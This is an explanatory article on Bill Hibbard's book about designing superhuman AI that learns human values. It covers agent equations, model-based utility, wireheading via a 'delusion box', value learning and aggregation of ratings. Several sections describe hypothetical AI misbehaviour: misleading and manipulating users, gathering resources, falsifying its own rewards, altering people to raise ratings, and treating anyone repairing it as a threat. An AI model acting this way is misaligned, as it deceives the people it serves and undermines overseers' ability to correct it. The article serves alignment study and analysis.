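# Bill Hibbard's Ethical Artificial Intelligence: a design for AI that learns human values

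## The book, its purpose and the agent equations it uses

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bill Hibbard, is a free book about how to design artificial intelligence (AI) systems that surpass human abilities and help people rather than harm them. Hibbard writes equations for how such systems would behave before anyone has built them, looks for ways the equations lead to harm, and proposes a design to avoid it. An AI of this design would learn a model of the world from experience, use that model to learn what people value, and act on their combined values.

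Hibbard, born in 1948, is an emeritus senior scientist at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he earned his degrees in mathematics and computer science. He is the principal author of Vis5D, Cave5D and VisAD, three open-source programs for displaying scientific data, and has published on the dangers of AI since 2001. His first book on the subject, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, came out in 2002. The publisher owned the copyright and charged more than $100 for a printed copy, and Hibbard could not give away electronic copies. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2015 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said this was largely why he put the new book on arXiv, the open repository of research papers. The book's first title page lists MIRI, a Berkeley group that studies AI safety, as one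 of his two affiliations.

The first version of the book, dated 5 November 2014, was a draft with a request for corrections. For the "First Edition" of 17 November 2015, Hibbard added short sections on ethics to the ends of chapters 3 and 4 and a note on a 2015 open letter in which many AI researchers called for work on making AI beneficial. Much of the technical content comes from earlier papers. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines an AI's goal in terms of the world model it has learned. Two 2012 papers, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, deal with human values and testing. Parts of chapters 4 and 8 draw on *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014).

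The book builds its design in order over eleven chapters. Chapter 1 describes the danger, chapter 2 gives the agent equations, and chapters 3 and 4 explain how an agent learns its model of the world. Chapter 5 covers unintended harmful actions. Chapters 6 to 8 present the design itself. Chapter 6 describes a goal that the agent cannot satisfy by deceiving itself, chapter 7 covers human values, and chapter 8 covers the problems of an agent that lives inside the world it models. Chapter 9 is about testing, chapter 10 about politics, and chapter 11 about the ultimate purpose of AI.

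### Omniscience and the hitman

In 2014, engineers still designed most of what an AI system knew about its surroundings. Hibbard's example is Google's self-driving car. Its designers could anticipate a cyclist coming up on the right as the car prepares to turn, and program the car to wait. The car's model of the world was also much narrower than its passengers', so people could judge whether it was adequate.

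Hibbard then imagines a corporation called Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion they can talk to. All the companions connect to one central AI, which learns from billions of conversations who influences whom, which ideas will spread and how to promote them. Engineers did not design this social model, and it is too complex for any human to understand. The chief executive therefore gives up trying to follow what the AI has discovered and tells it to "maximize profits." A person given that instruction would weigh it against ordinary norms, but the AI will respect those norms only where breaking them would reduce profits. It might stir up a public movement against regulating AI, encourage its users' addiction to it, or shift the blame for the damage it causes to someone else, even if the chief executive wanted none of this.

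Adding "but don't harm anyone" does not help much, because someone then has to define harm. It is unclear, for example, whether driving a hard bargain or lobbying counts. If the company is generous to everybody, it will fail and harm its stockholders. Hibbard finds the same problem in Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. A robot police officer who sees a hitman aim at a victim must either injure the hitman or let the victim come to harm, and the First Law forbids both.

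Hibbard solves this by giving every outcome a number. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Their values in his table run from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt). Each step up in the victim's condition adds 0.4, and each step up in the hitman's adds 0.1. For each action, the robot estimates the probability of every outcome, multiplies it by that outcome's value and adds the results.

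| Outcome | Value | Probability if the robot shoots | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitman dead, victim unhurt | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim unhurt | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim wounded | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim dead | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Both unhurt | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Hitman unhurt, victim wounded | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Hitman unhurt, victim dead | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
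| **Expected value** | | **0.764** | **0.36** |

The robot shoots. The ambiguity is gone, but the designers now make the moral judgment when they set the table of values. If they had weighted the two men equally, at 0.25 a step, the totals would be 0.5525 for shooting and 0.6 for holding fire, so the robot would not shoot, leaving the victim at risk.

### From one decision to a lifetime of them

The hitman case involves a single choice, but an agent that acts for years needs the same kind of sum over long chains of events, which chapter 2 provides. At each time step, the agent sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o. The interaction history h is the sequence so far, (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). The notation ha means h followed by a new action a, and hao means ha followed by the resulting observation o.

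The agent also has a model of its environment, a function ρ that gives each history a probability. From this it gets its predictions:

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σ ρ(hao′), with the sum over all possible observations o′.

The chance of seeing o after doing a is o's share of the total probability of everything the agent might see at that point. For example, if a is driving down a certain street and o is seeing a certain diner, ρ(o | ha) is the chance that the agent sees the diner on that street, given everything it has experienced so far.

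Next comes a utility function u, which gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Hibbard attaches utility to histories because an agent has no other information about outcomes. He also discounts the future, as accountants do: a dollar of profit next year is worth only some fraction γ of a dollar now, and a dollar in two years γ². Three equations (2.3 to 2.5 in the book) then define the agent:

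v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha), taking the best available action a

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summing over observations o

π(h) = the action a for which v(ha) is greatest

The first equation defines the value of a history as its present utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second calculates the value of an action by averaging over the environment's possible responses. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation alternates between actions and responses, much as chess analysis alternates between the two players' moves. The result is finite because u never exceeds 1 and γ is less than 1.

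The calculation is also far too large to carry out. With ten actions and ten observations, each step ahead multiplies the number of histories by 100, so ten steps give 10²⁰ histories. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes this assumption of unbounded computing power as a serious drawback of the whole classical picture. Hibbard uses the equations to work out on paper how the agents they define would misbehave, and he leaves agents that must approximate the equations to chapter 8.

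### Learning the model

The best-known theoretical definition of ρ comes from AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations in response to its actions, and gives a program q of length |q| bits the weight 2^(−|q|), so shorter programs count for more. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited memory. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop, and so there is no way to confirm that a search through AIXI's candidates is complete. AIXI also takes its utility from rewards sent by the environment, which leaves its designers no way to express an ethical preference. Hibbard keeps AIXI's learning method but does not use these rewards.

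He then makes everything finite. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so Hibbard sees no need for a theory with infinite memory (he uses the same point against colleagues who want agents to rely on logical proof). His agents model the world with what he calls finite stochastic loop programs. These have a fixed amount of memory, loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, no functions that call themselves, and a source of random numbers. Every such program stops. Given a history h, the environment model is the single program

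λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|),

where P(h | q) is the probability that program q would have produced the observations in h. The agent's predictions are then the predictions of λ(h).

A small example from the book illustrates the two factors. Let the history be (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1), three actions with the observations 1, 0, 1. One program ignores the agent and outputs 1 with probability 0.8, so it gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second program has two internal states and a table of sixteen transition probabilities. It can produce the history along two paths, with probabilities 0.024 and 0.2, for a total of 0.224. The second program fits better by a factor of 1.75. But each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the better fit does not offset even one extra bit, and the table surely needs more than that. After three observations, λ(h) would be the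 first program. If the second is closer to the truth, its advantage in fit will tend to grow with more observations, while its penalty for length stays the same.

A short proof shows that a computer can find λ(h). A program that stores the observations and plays them back fits perfectly, so if it is n bits long it scores 2^(−n). Any program longer than n bits must score less, however well it fits, so the agent only has to try the finitely many programs of up to n bits. However, the work grows exponentially with the length of the history, and Hibbard says that the procedure is not practical.

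The single program that the agent picks as most probable may not be the true one, since a shorter program that behaves identically to the true one will always be more probable. Hibbard shows that, for programs that settle into one recurring set of states, the chosen model and the true one come to behave very similarly as the history grows. But his averages treat all sequences of actions as equally likely, and an agent that maximizes utility does not act at random. The result is therefore less reassuring about unusual situations that the agent itself brings about.

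### Is a utility function general enough?

All of this assumes that a utility function can express whatever preferences we want an agent to have. Hibbard points out that numbers can express any preferences among histories that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. An agent that violates either condition may be unable to choose. A utility function can also represent a code of rules, by lowering a history's utility according to how many rules the agent breaks in it and how serious they are. In the MIRI interview, Hibbard concluded that an analysis of utility maximizers covers every AI that can decide among outcomes.

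The economists' version of the argument, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, needs two further conditions because it deals with gambles. Hibbard does without them by starting from a ranking of outcomes and using expected values to choose between gambles. But expected values depend on how far apart the outcomes' values are, and a ranking doesn't determine that. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper that computes utilities from the choices of language models, starts from the same two conditions as Hibbard and notes that they fix the numbers only up to monotonic transformations, meaning any rescaling that keeps the order. If the nine hitman outcomes keep their order, but the lowest eight get values from 0 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01 and both men unhurt gets 1, shooting has an expected value of about 0.07 and holding fire about 0.12. The robot then holds fire instead of shooting,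 although the ranking hasn't changed. So whoever specifies human values for such an agent has to get the distances between them right as well as the order.

Another objection is that the framework is too general. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories, such as one that gives 1 to each action the agent would in fact take and 0 to all others. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect utility maximizer, but it need not have goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts this logic but holds that it misses an important connection. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, offers one such connection. Pressure toward consistent preferences can matter without ruling out any behavior, if it makes some behaviors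 more likely than others. For instance, an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns it to its starting point with less money, and competition may eliminate such agents.

Shah's point limits what Hibbard can claim. Hibbard defines utility functions over whole histories, and any behavior can be described as maximizing some function of that kind. The fact that an AI can be described as a utility maximizer therefore does not show that it will be dangerous. To argue that it will be, one must also assume that its utility depends on results in the world. This is a small concession for Hibbard's own design, because its designers deliberately give it such a utility function.

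Hibbard's claim that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot decide is even weaker, because people with such preferences make choices all the time. If a woman cannot rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, and one more dollar for Lisbon doesn't make her prefer it, then she isn't indifferent and her preferences are incomplete. Hibbard distinguishes this "don't know" from the "don't care" of indifference, but he assumes that it leaves an agent unable to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes one way people choose in such cases, in which they first rule out every option that is worse than some other, then pick among the rest by a secondary criterion, often partly at random.

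The usual reply is that someone can exploit the gap in the woman's preferences. She might swap Lisbon for Oslo, then pay a dollar to swap back, and end up a dollar poorer. But she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, and if she can foresee the offers, this policy never forces her to act against a preference. So an agent can make decisions without the complete preferences that Hibbard's equations assume. Hibbard gives a better argument for completeness elsewhere in chapter 2. A powerful AI will face the hard comparisons whether or not people have made up their minds, and where they have given it no preference, some non-human process will choose for them.

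### Actions nobody intended

Chapter 5 describes what a utility maximizer does on the way to its goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself, to keep its utility function from changing and to gather resources. Hibbard adds a long list of social behaviors, including learning other people's secrets, keeping its own, misleading people, confusing them with complexity, and making itself loved. As a harmless example, he describes a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello, which improved greatly once he let it count the moves open to itself minus those open to its opponent. It learned to leave people with one or two legal moves, and soon nobody in his department could beat it. An AI like Omniscience's could similarly narrow its users' options by not mentioning some of them.

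Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Hibbard prefers "unintended instrumental actions," because his equations contain no separate drives. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, so it will spy, lie or seize resources only if doing so raises expected utility. If people prefer histories without spying and lying, some utility function expresses that preference, and an agent maximizing it would spy or lie only if something else in the function outweighed that preference.

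The equations cannot represent an agent being switched off, the event that self-protection is meant to prevent, because they assume an agent that cannot die, whose utility function never changes and whose workings nothing outside can affect. Chapter 8 tries to fix this. The larger difficulty is that proving a suitable utility function exists does not help find it. Hibbard considers harmful actions too numerous and too subtle to list and block one at a time, so the agent's safety depends entirely on its utility function.

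## Defining the AI's goal from a learned model of the world and of people

A utility function is useless if the agent can raise its score without improving anything in the world. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward centers of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that turned on the current. In later experiments, rats given a choice between the current and food chose the current until they starved. AI researchers call the equivalent failure in a machine wireheading. Chapter 6 of Hibbard's book covers one form of it, self-delusion, in which an agent falsifies its own observations.

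### The delusion box

The AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave self-delusion a mathematical form in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program d. The environment produces an observation, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives the result. The box stands for any way a capable machine might gain control of its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

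If an agent's utility is a reward contained in its observations, it will program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds, and P will eventually exceed it for an agent that explores a world with such a box.

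Other goals lead to the same result. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain pattern will have the box produce the shortest pattern that counts as success, and an agent whose goal is to predict correctly will have it produce something predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks surprising information has a reason to avoid constant use of the box, because it learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself. Hibbard does not consider this a solution, since curiosity is a very specialized goal and an agent could still do harm in pursuing it.

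A deluded agent can also be dangerous. It can falsify its reward while keeping the rest of its observations accurate, so it can still plan. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and argue that the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code. Anyone who tried to repair such an agent would be a threat to it.

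### Utility from the model's states

Hibbard's remedy is that an agent's utility should depend on the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. He came to this by thinking about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not what he is seeing. A film about happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he knows it is a film.

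Let qₘ be the model λ(hₘ) that the agent has learned from its history hₘ. As the history continues, the model passes through internal states, and each possible sequence of states z is one account of what is happening in the world. Equation 6.9 defines utility as an average over these accounts:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, qₘ) · u_model(h, z)

Here u_model rates a single account, and P is the probability of that account given the history of the agent's actions and observations. Suppose the designers want John Smith to be healthy and assign 1 to health and 0 to illness. If, given the history, he has a 70% chance of being healthy, the history's utility is 0.7. The agent cannot raise this number by showing itself pictures of a healthy John Smith, because the history includes its own actions, so the model's probabilities reflect where the pictures came from.

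Hibbard tests the idea in a tiny world with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. They change as follows:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value otherwise

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

The expression "x xor y" is true when exactly one of x and y is true. The agent can see s and v but never r. It also has a switch b that works as a delusion box. While b is on, the agent sees values it chooses in place of s and v. Its utility at each step is 1 if one of its actions, a, matches r, and 0 otherwise.

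The agent first spends a training period learning these rules. The values of s and v usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they cannot keep track of a seven-step cycle without a hidden third variable. The cycle also usually resumes at the right place after the agent has had the switch on for a while, which means the cycle continues in the world while the agent isn't observing it. Hibbard used a short Java program to check all the simplest candidate rules and found only one set that produces the cycle.

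According to the book, the agent will then match r on 99% of steps if it keeps observing and on 50% if it leaves the switch on. The first figure is slightly wrong and should be 100%, because the current value of r is the previous value of s, which an observing agent has just seen. If the agent turns on the switch for one step, it misses a value of s and has to infer it from older ones, which succeeds 99% of the time. As the blind period grows, unseen reversals accumulate and the accuracy falls toward 50%. The conclusion that the agent will leave the switch off still holds, because it loses something with each blind step. But it loses only 0.01 from a single blind step, so quite a small benefit from another source could outweigh the loss.

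In a second example, the agent can observe the variable that its utility depends on. This variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent gets a utility of 1 when its previous action matches the current value. Hibbard calculates that the agent is certain to match on three of every four steps and guesses on the other, so its utility averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that leaves its switch on. His figure assumes that the agent sees each observation before it chooses the action for that step. But the book defines the action as coming first, so the agent has to guess twice in every four steps and averages 0.75.

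In either case, the agent needs to observe the environment only once per cycle, when the new value appears. It could delude itself on the other three steps without doing any worse. The example therefore shows that the agent won't delude itself permanently, but not that it will never use the delusion box.

Hibbard explains both results by saying the agent must sharpen the probabilities in equation 6.9 to maximize its utility. This is true in his examples because their utility functions reward correct guesses, but it isn't true of John Smith's health. If the chance that he is healthy is 70%, checking on him will bring the probability closer to 0 or 1, but the average over the possible results is still 0.7. The agent gains from checking only if it can do something with the answer, such as call a doctor. A utility function of this kind removes the reward for false observations, but gives the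 agent a reason to make true ones only when they would improve its later choices.

An agent in a deterministic world also loses its motive to observe once it has an accurate model and knows the current state. Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever be in that position. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he acknowledges that he has two examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. Designers can also choose the wrong states to reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example of a utility function that depends on states but favors self-delusion, because it counts the reward as it appears after tampering.

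### Matching a description to the model

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer directly to any part of the model. Instead they write a description, and the agent searches the model for something that fits. For John Smith, the description might include his name, address and photographs. *Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges that a description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case it finds a match. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this, but accepts that the method cannot work in a world they know nothing about.

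A good match may also stop working when the agent improves its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it replaces its model with a quantum one, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent then has to translate its goal into the new model's terms before it can plan.

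De Blanc proposes a translation method and tries it on a small case. An agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, but then discovers that there are five. The method looks for a mapping between the two models that allows each to be used to predict the other's behavior as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, both ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new center position was split about evenly between the two old middle positions, so the agent would still go to the right end. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. Hibbard's designers would also have to describe their goal for a model that nobody understands, whereas de Blanc's programmers understood the model in which they first stated theirs.

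The agent can also match the description to the wrong thing. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, notes that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He means that a bad model leads to disasters much simpler than wireheading. This is a fair reply to anyone who singles out his design for this weakness, but the safety of his agent therefore depends on how accurate its model is.

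### Learning values by watching and asking

Chapter 7 moves from John Smith's health to the other things people care about. There is evidence that people could not describe their values accurately if asked to write them down. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons. One reason was "I like her smile," although the woman in the chosen photograph had looked solemn. In another study, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half of a patient's brain, which surgeons had disconnected from the left. The patient got up and, when asked why, said he wanted a drink.

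Hibbard compares human values to language. Translation programs that used rules written by linguists did poorly because language has too many special cases, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of text did better. He expects that learning values statistically will also work better than writing rules for them. The photograph experiment supports him in part, since it suggests that people's choices are better evidence of their values than their explanations are. But the men accepted a choice they had not made, so their answers about a particular case can be unreliable too.

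Muehlhauser and Helm consider it unsafe for an AI to learn ethics from examples. They repeat a well-known story, which may not be true, about army researchers who trained a network to find tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and the others on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognize the weather. A very powerful AI would create situations unlike any in its training, where such a mistake could matter a great deal. They would rather base an AI's goal on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, whereas Hibbard's agent is designed to learn what people value as they are.

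Learning values statistically requires a powerful AI, but it isn't safe to let a powerful AI act until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore divides the work between two agents. The observing agent, π_model, watches people for a period its designers choose, then reports the environment model λ(hₘ) and takes no other action. To learn how the world responds to actions, it observes many simpler surrogate agents, each of which talks with one person. The surrogates don't communicate with each other, so none of them can build a model of society like the Omniscience AI's. A surrogate could still manipulate the person it talks to, however, and Hibbard says little about what goals the surrogates should have.

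Proposition 7.1 states that π_model will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The proof is that the observing agent chooses λ(hₘ) by a score that depends only on the candidate program and the history hₘ, which is complete before the agent makes its report. A false report therefore cannot improve the score, and the agent never calculates what effect its report will have.

But predictions can influence what they predict. If people read a model's forecast of a bank run, they may withdraw their money and cause one. The proposition covers a single report, but Hibbard later has the acting agent learn a new model regularly, perhaps at every time step, so later histories will include people's reactions to earlier models. The equations still give the learner no motive to cause the bank run, because each model only has to fit past events. But the forecast can cause the run anyway, and the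 next model will be fitted to the run as ordinary evidence about how people behave.

The designers could introduce a motive of sorts for self-fulfilling forecasts. If they try several learning methods and keep the one whose forecasts most often come true, they will favor methods that produce such forecasts. Hibbard's proof also assumes an exact search for the best program, so it does not cover the approximate search the designers would have to use.

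Once the model exists, a second agent, the acting agent π_act, uses it to find out what people value. The model contains a model human for each person, and π_act can talk to model humans in ordinary language, just as the surrogates talked to the real people. For each possible future z′, it asks the model human to rate recent experience on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer may vary, so equation 7.7 takes an average:

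rating = Σ P(z″ | z′) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Each z″ is one way the conversation might go, and w(z″) is the rating the model human gives in it. The sums include only conversations that end with an answer within a reasonable time. For example, suppose a model human answers 0.9 with probability 0.5, answers 0.6 with probability 0.3, and otherwise doesn't answer. The rating is (0.45 + 0.18) / 0.8, or about 0.79. For young children, the models of their parents or guardians answer instead.

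The method's main attraction is that nobody has to understand how the model works to use it. It can also collect ratings of far more futures than real people could consider. Hibbard argues that model humans could answer accurately, just as long-married couples can often finish each other's sentences. But couples do this in familiar situations, while the model humans would have to judge futures unlike anything in the data. Answers that are accurate on average may also not be accurate enough, because the acting agent looks for the futures with the highest ratings and will tend to pick ones that the model humans mistakenly rate too highly.

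### Keeping the agent from altering people

An agent whose goal is to get high ratings from people can achieve it by changing those people. Hibbard's first proposal for safe AI, in 2001, had this flaw. It called for simple machines to learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recognition into more powerful machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalized when they were unhappy.

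In a May 2003 mailing list message, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria drug would meet this definition of happiness, and so would vast numbers of microscopic mannequins (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). Yudkowsky later wrote of a galaxy covered with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a human face.

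In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding which of them should count as a smile depends on what people want. Many definitions of a smile fit the same training photographs, so the photographs don't determine which one the AI will learn. Current AI models can easily tell a drawn smiley face from a happy person, so Hibbard was right to expect good recognition. But Yudkowsky also raised an objection that applies even if recognition is perfect. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can fix their faces in permanent smiles.

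In chapter 7, Hibbard concedes that his 2001 proposal could lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. He credits the point to Marcus Hutter, who had discussed an AI that manipulates or threatens the people who reward it, and to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, but doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Altering people in this way is known as corrupting the reward generator. A model-based utility function cannot prevent it, because the agent isn't deceiving itself and its model correctly represents people who really do give high ratings.

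Equation 7.7 has the same flaw, because it uses future people's ratings of their own lives, and the agent may have altered those people by then. Hibbard therefore separates the person judging from the world being judged. In equation 7.9, the acting agent runs two copies of the model, one at the time of the judge and the other at the end of the future z′. The agent gives the judge an interactive tour of that future, with pictures and sound. The judge chooses where to look and the agent relays what is there, until the judge gives a rating. As before, the equation averages over the ways this exchange might go.

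Equations 7.10 to 7.12 average these ratings over the possible states of the judge, over all the people and over the possible states of the future world. The result is a utility function with three arguments:

u(hₘ, hₓ, h′)

The agent learns its model from hₘ, takes people's values as they are at the end of hₓ, and judges the future h′. Equation 7.13 then sets hₓ equal to hₘ, so that present people do the judging:

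u(hₘ, h′) = u(hₘ, hₘ, h′)

Suppose the agent can either cure Anna's arthritis or give her an operation that would make her content with anything that happened to her. After the operation, she would rate her life at 1, but if shown this future now, she would rate it at 0.1. She would rate life with the cure at 0.8 both now and later. The agent prefers the operation under equation 7.7 and the cure under equation 7.13. Under equation 7.13, it gains nothing by changing Anna's values, because the values that count are already fixed in the past. Proposition 7.1 relies on the same idea.

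The tour is a weak point because the judge sees only a short period at the end of each future. Hibbard admits that people judge a future less accurately by seeing it than by living in it, but he expects that as a group they would give low ratings to any catastrophe they saw. The agent can no longer benefit from deceiving itself, but it chooses among futures by these ratings, so it will favor worlds that look good on a short visit, including those whose faults a visitor would not notice.

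## Combining many people's values and updating them over time

To choose between futures, the acting agent needs a single number for each one. Equation 7.11 takes a plain average of the model humans' ratings:

u(future) = Σ u_d(future) / |D|

Here D is the list of people whose values count, |D| is the number of people in it, and u_d is person d's rating. Hibbard admits that adding different people's utilities has no rigorous basis. He does it because an AI that cannot combine values can serve only one person, and if that AI were powerful, it would make that person a dictator.

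Hibbard expects averaging to balance people's interests. Everyone rates outcomes on the same scale from 0 to 1, which he likens to "one person, one vote." Aims that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding catastrophe, will get high averages. He also expects averaging to reduce noise, because individuals rate outcomes inconsistently and their errors will partly cancel.

The comparison with voting is loose. Hibbard points out that a person who rates every future the same has no effect on the agent's choices. By the same reasoning, someone whose ratings run from 0.4 to 0.6 has about a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale, even if they care just as much.

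The argument about noise also has a limit, because people who disagree are not necessarily making errors. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In RLHF, developers train a language model toward the answers people prefer when they compare several. The method usually treats conflicting preferences as noisy measurements of one common standard. An average like Hibbard's reduces random error but also settles real conflicts, and the result does not show which of the two has happened.

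### Comparing one person's ratings with another's

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five desirable conditions at once. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent ranking for society and respect unanimous preferences. It must also compare two options using only people's preferences between those two, and it must not simply follow one person.

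Hibbard's agent collects ratings, which can contain more information than rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. But the ratings have to be comparable between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that adding utilities requires a common unit, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 must represent the same gain for everyone. The encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* adds that if people may have very different standards for awarding grades, their grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result very similar to Arrow's applies.

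The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. He proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This supports Hibbard's decision to add utilities but does not determine the weights, so giving everyone's 0-to-1 ratings equal weight is a further ethical choice.

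Designers could try to avoid comparisons by rescaling each person's ratings so that their worst future gets 0 and their best gets 1. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a similar step, scaling each stakeholder's preference weights to the same overall length before averaging them. But the choice between two futures can then depend on a third. If Anna considers a new possible future far worse than the rest, her ratings of the others move closer together, and she has less influence over the choice among those futures.

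People also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Anna and Ben rate a park at 0.6 and a stadium at 0.5, while Carl rates the park at 0.5 and the stadium at 0.6. The park wins with an average of 0.567 to 0.533. If Carl instead claims the park is worth 0 and the stadium 1, the stadium wins by 0.667 to 0.4. If all three exaggerate like this, the result is an ordinary majority vote, and the agent learns nothing about how strong anyone's preference is.

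Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this problem in AI training. They proved that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that, with k raters, any method that never rewards dishonesty achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. Their partial remedy uses cautious estimates and replaces an average with a median. Under some extra assumptions, raters gain little from lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

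A simple median would stop Carl from swaying the result, because the park's median stays at 0.6 and the stadium's at 0.5 whatever he claims. But the medians would also stay the same if the park really did ruin his life.

Hibbard's agent questions models of people, but exaggerated ratings are still a problem because an accurate model of Carl will exaggerate whenever Carl would. Hibbard also wants the public to know how the AI works, so Carl would know what his ratings were for.

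### Helping the people who are worst off

An average can favor a future in which most people do well and a few do very badly. The philosopher John Rawls opposed average utilitarianism for this kind of reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people should choose the rules of society without knowing what position they will have in it. Economic inequalities would then be acceptable only if they most benefited the least well-off and came with positions open to everyone. Hibbard turns this into equation 7.14, which gives each future the lowest rating that anyone gives it:

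u(future) = min u_d(future)

Hibbard rejects this rule as politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies also help people who are not at the bottom. It also fails if one inconsolable person rates every future at 0, because every future then has the same minimum and the agent has no basis for choosing.

This second objection applies more to Hibbard's version than to Rawls's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls focused on "primary goods," such as rights and income, which a society can provide even to someone who is never satisfied. Rawls also endorsed breaking ties by comparing outcomes for the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. With that rule, a person who rated everything at 0 would no longer prevent the agent from choosing between outcomes.

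Hibbard's compromise, equation 7.15, applies a function f to each rating before averaging:

u(future) = Σ f(u_d(future)) / |D|

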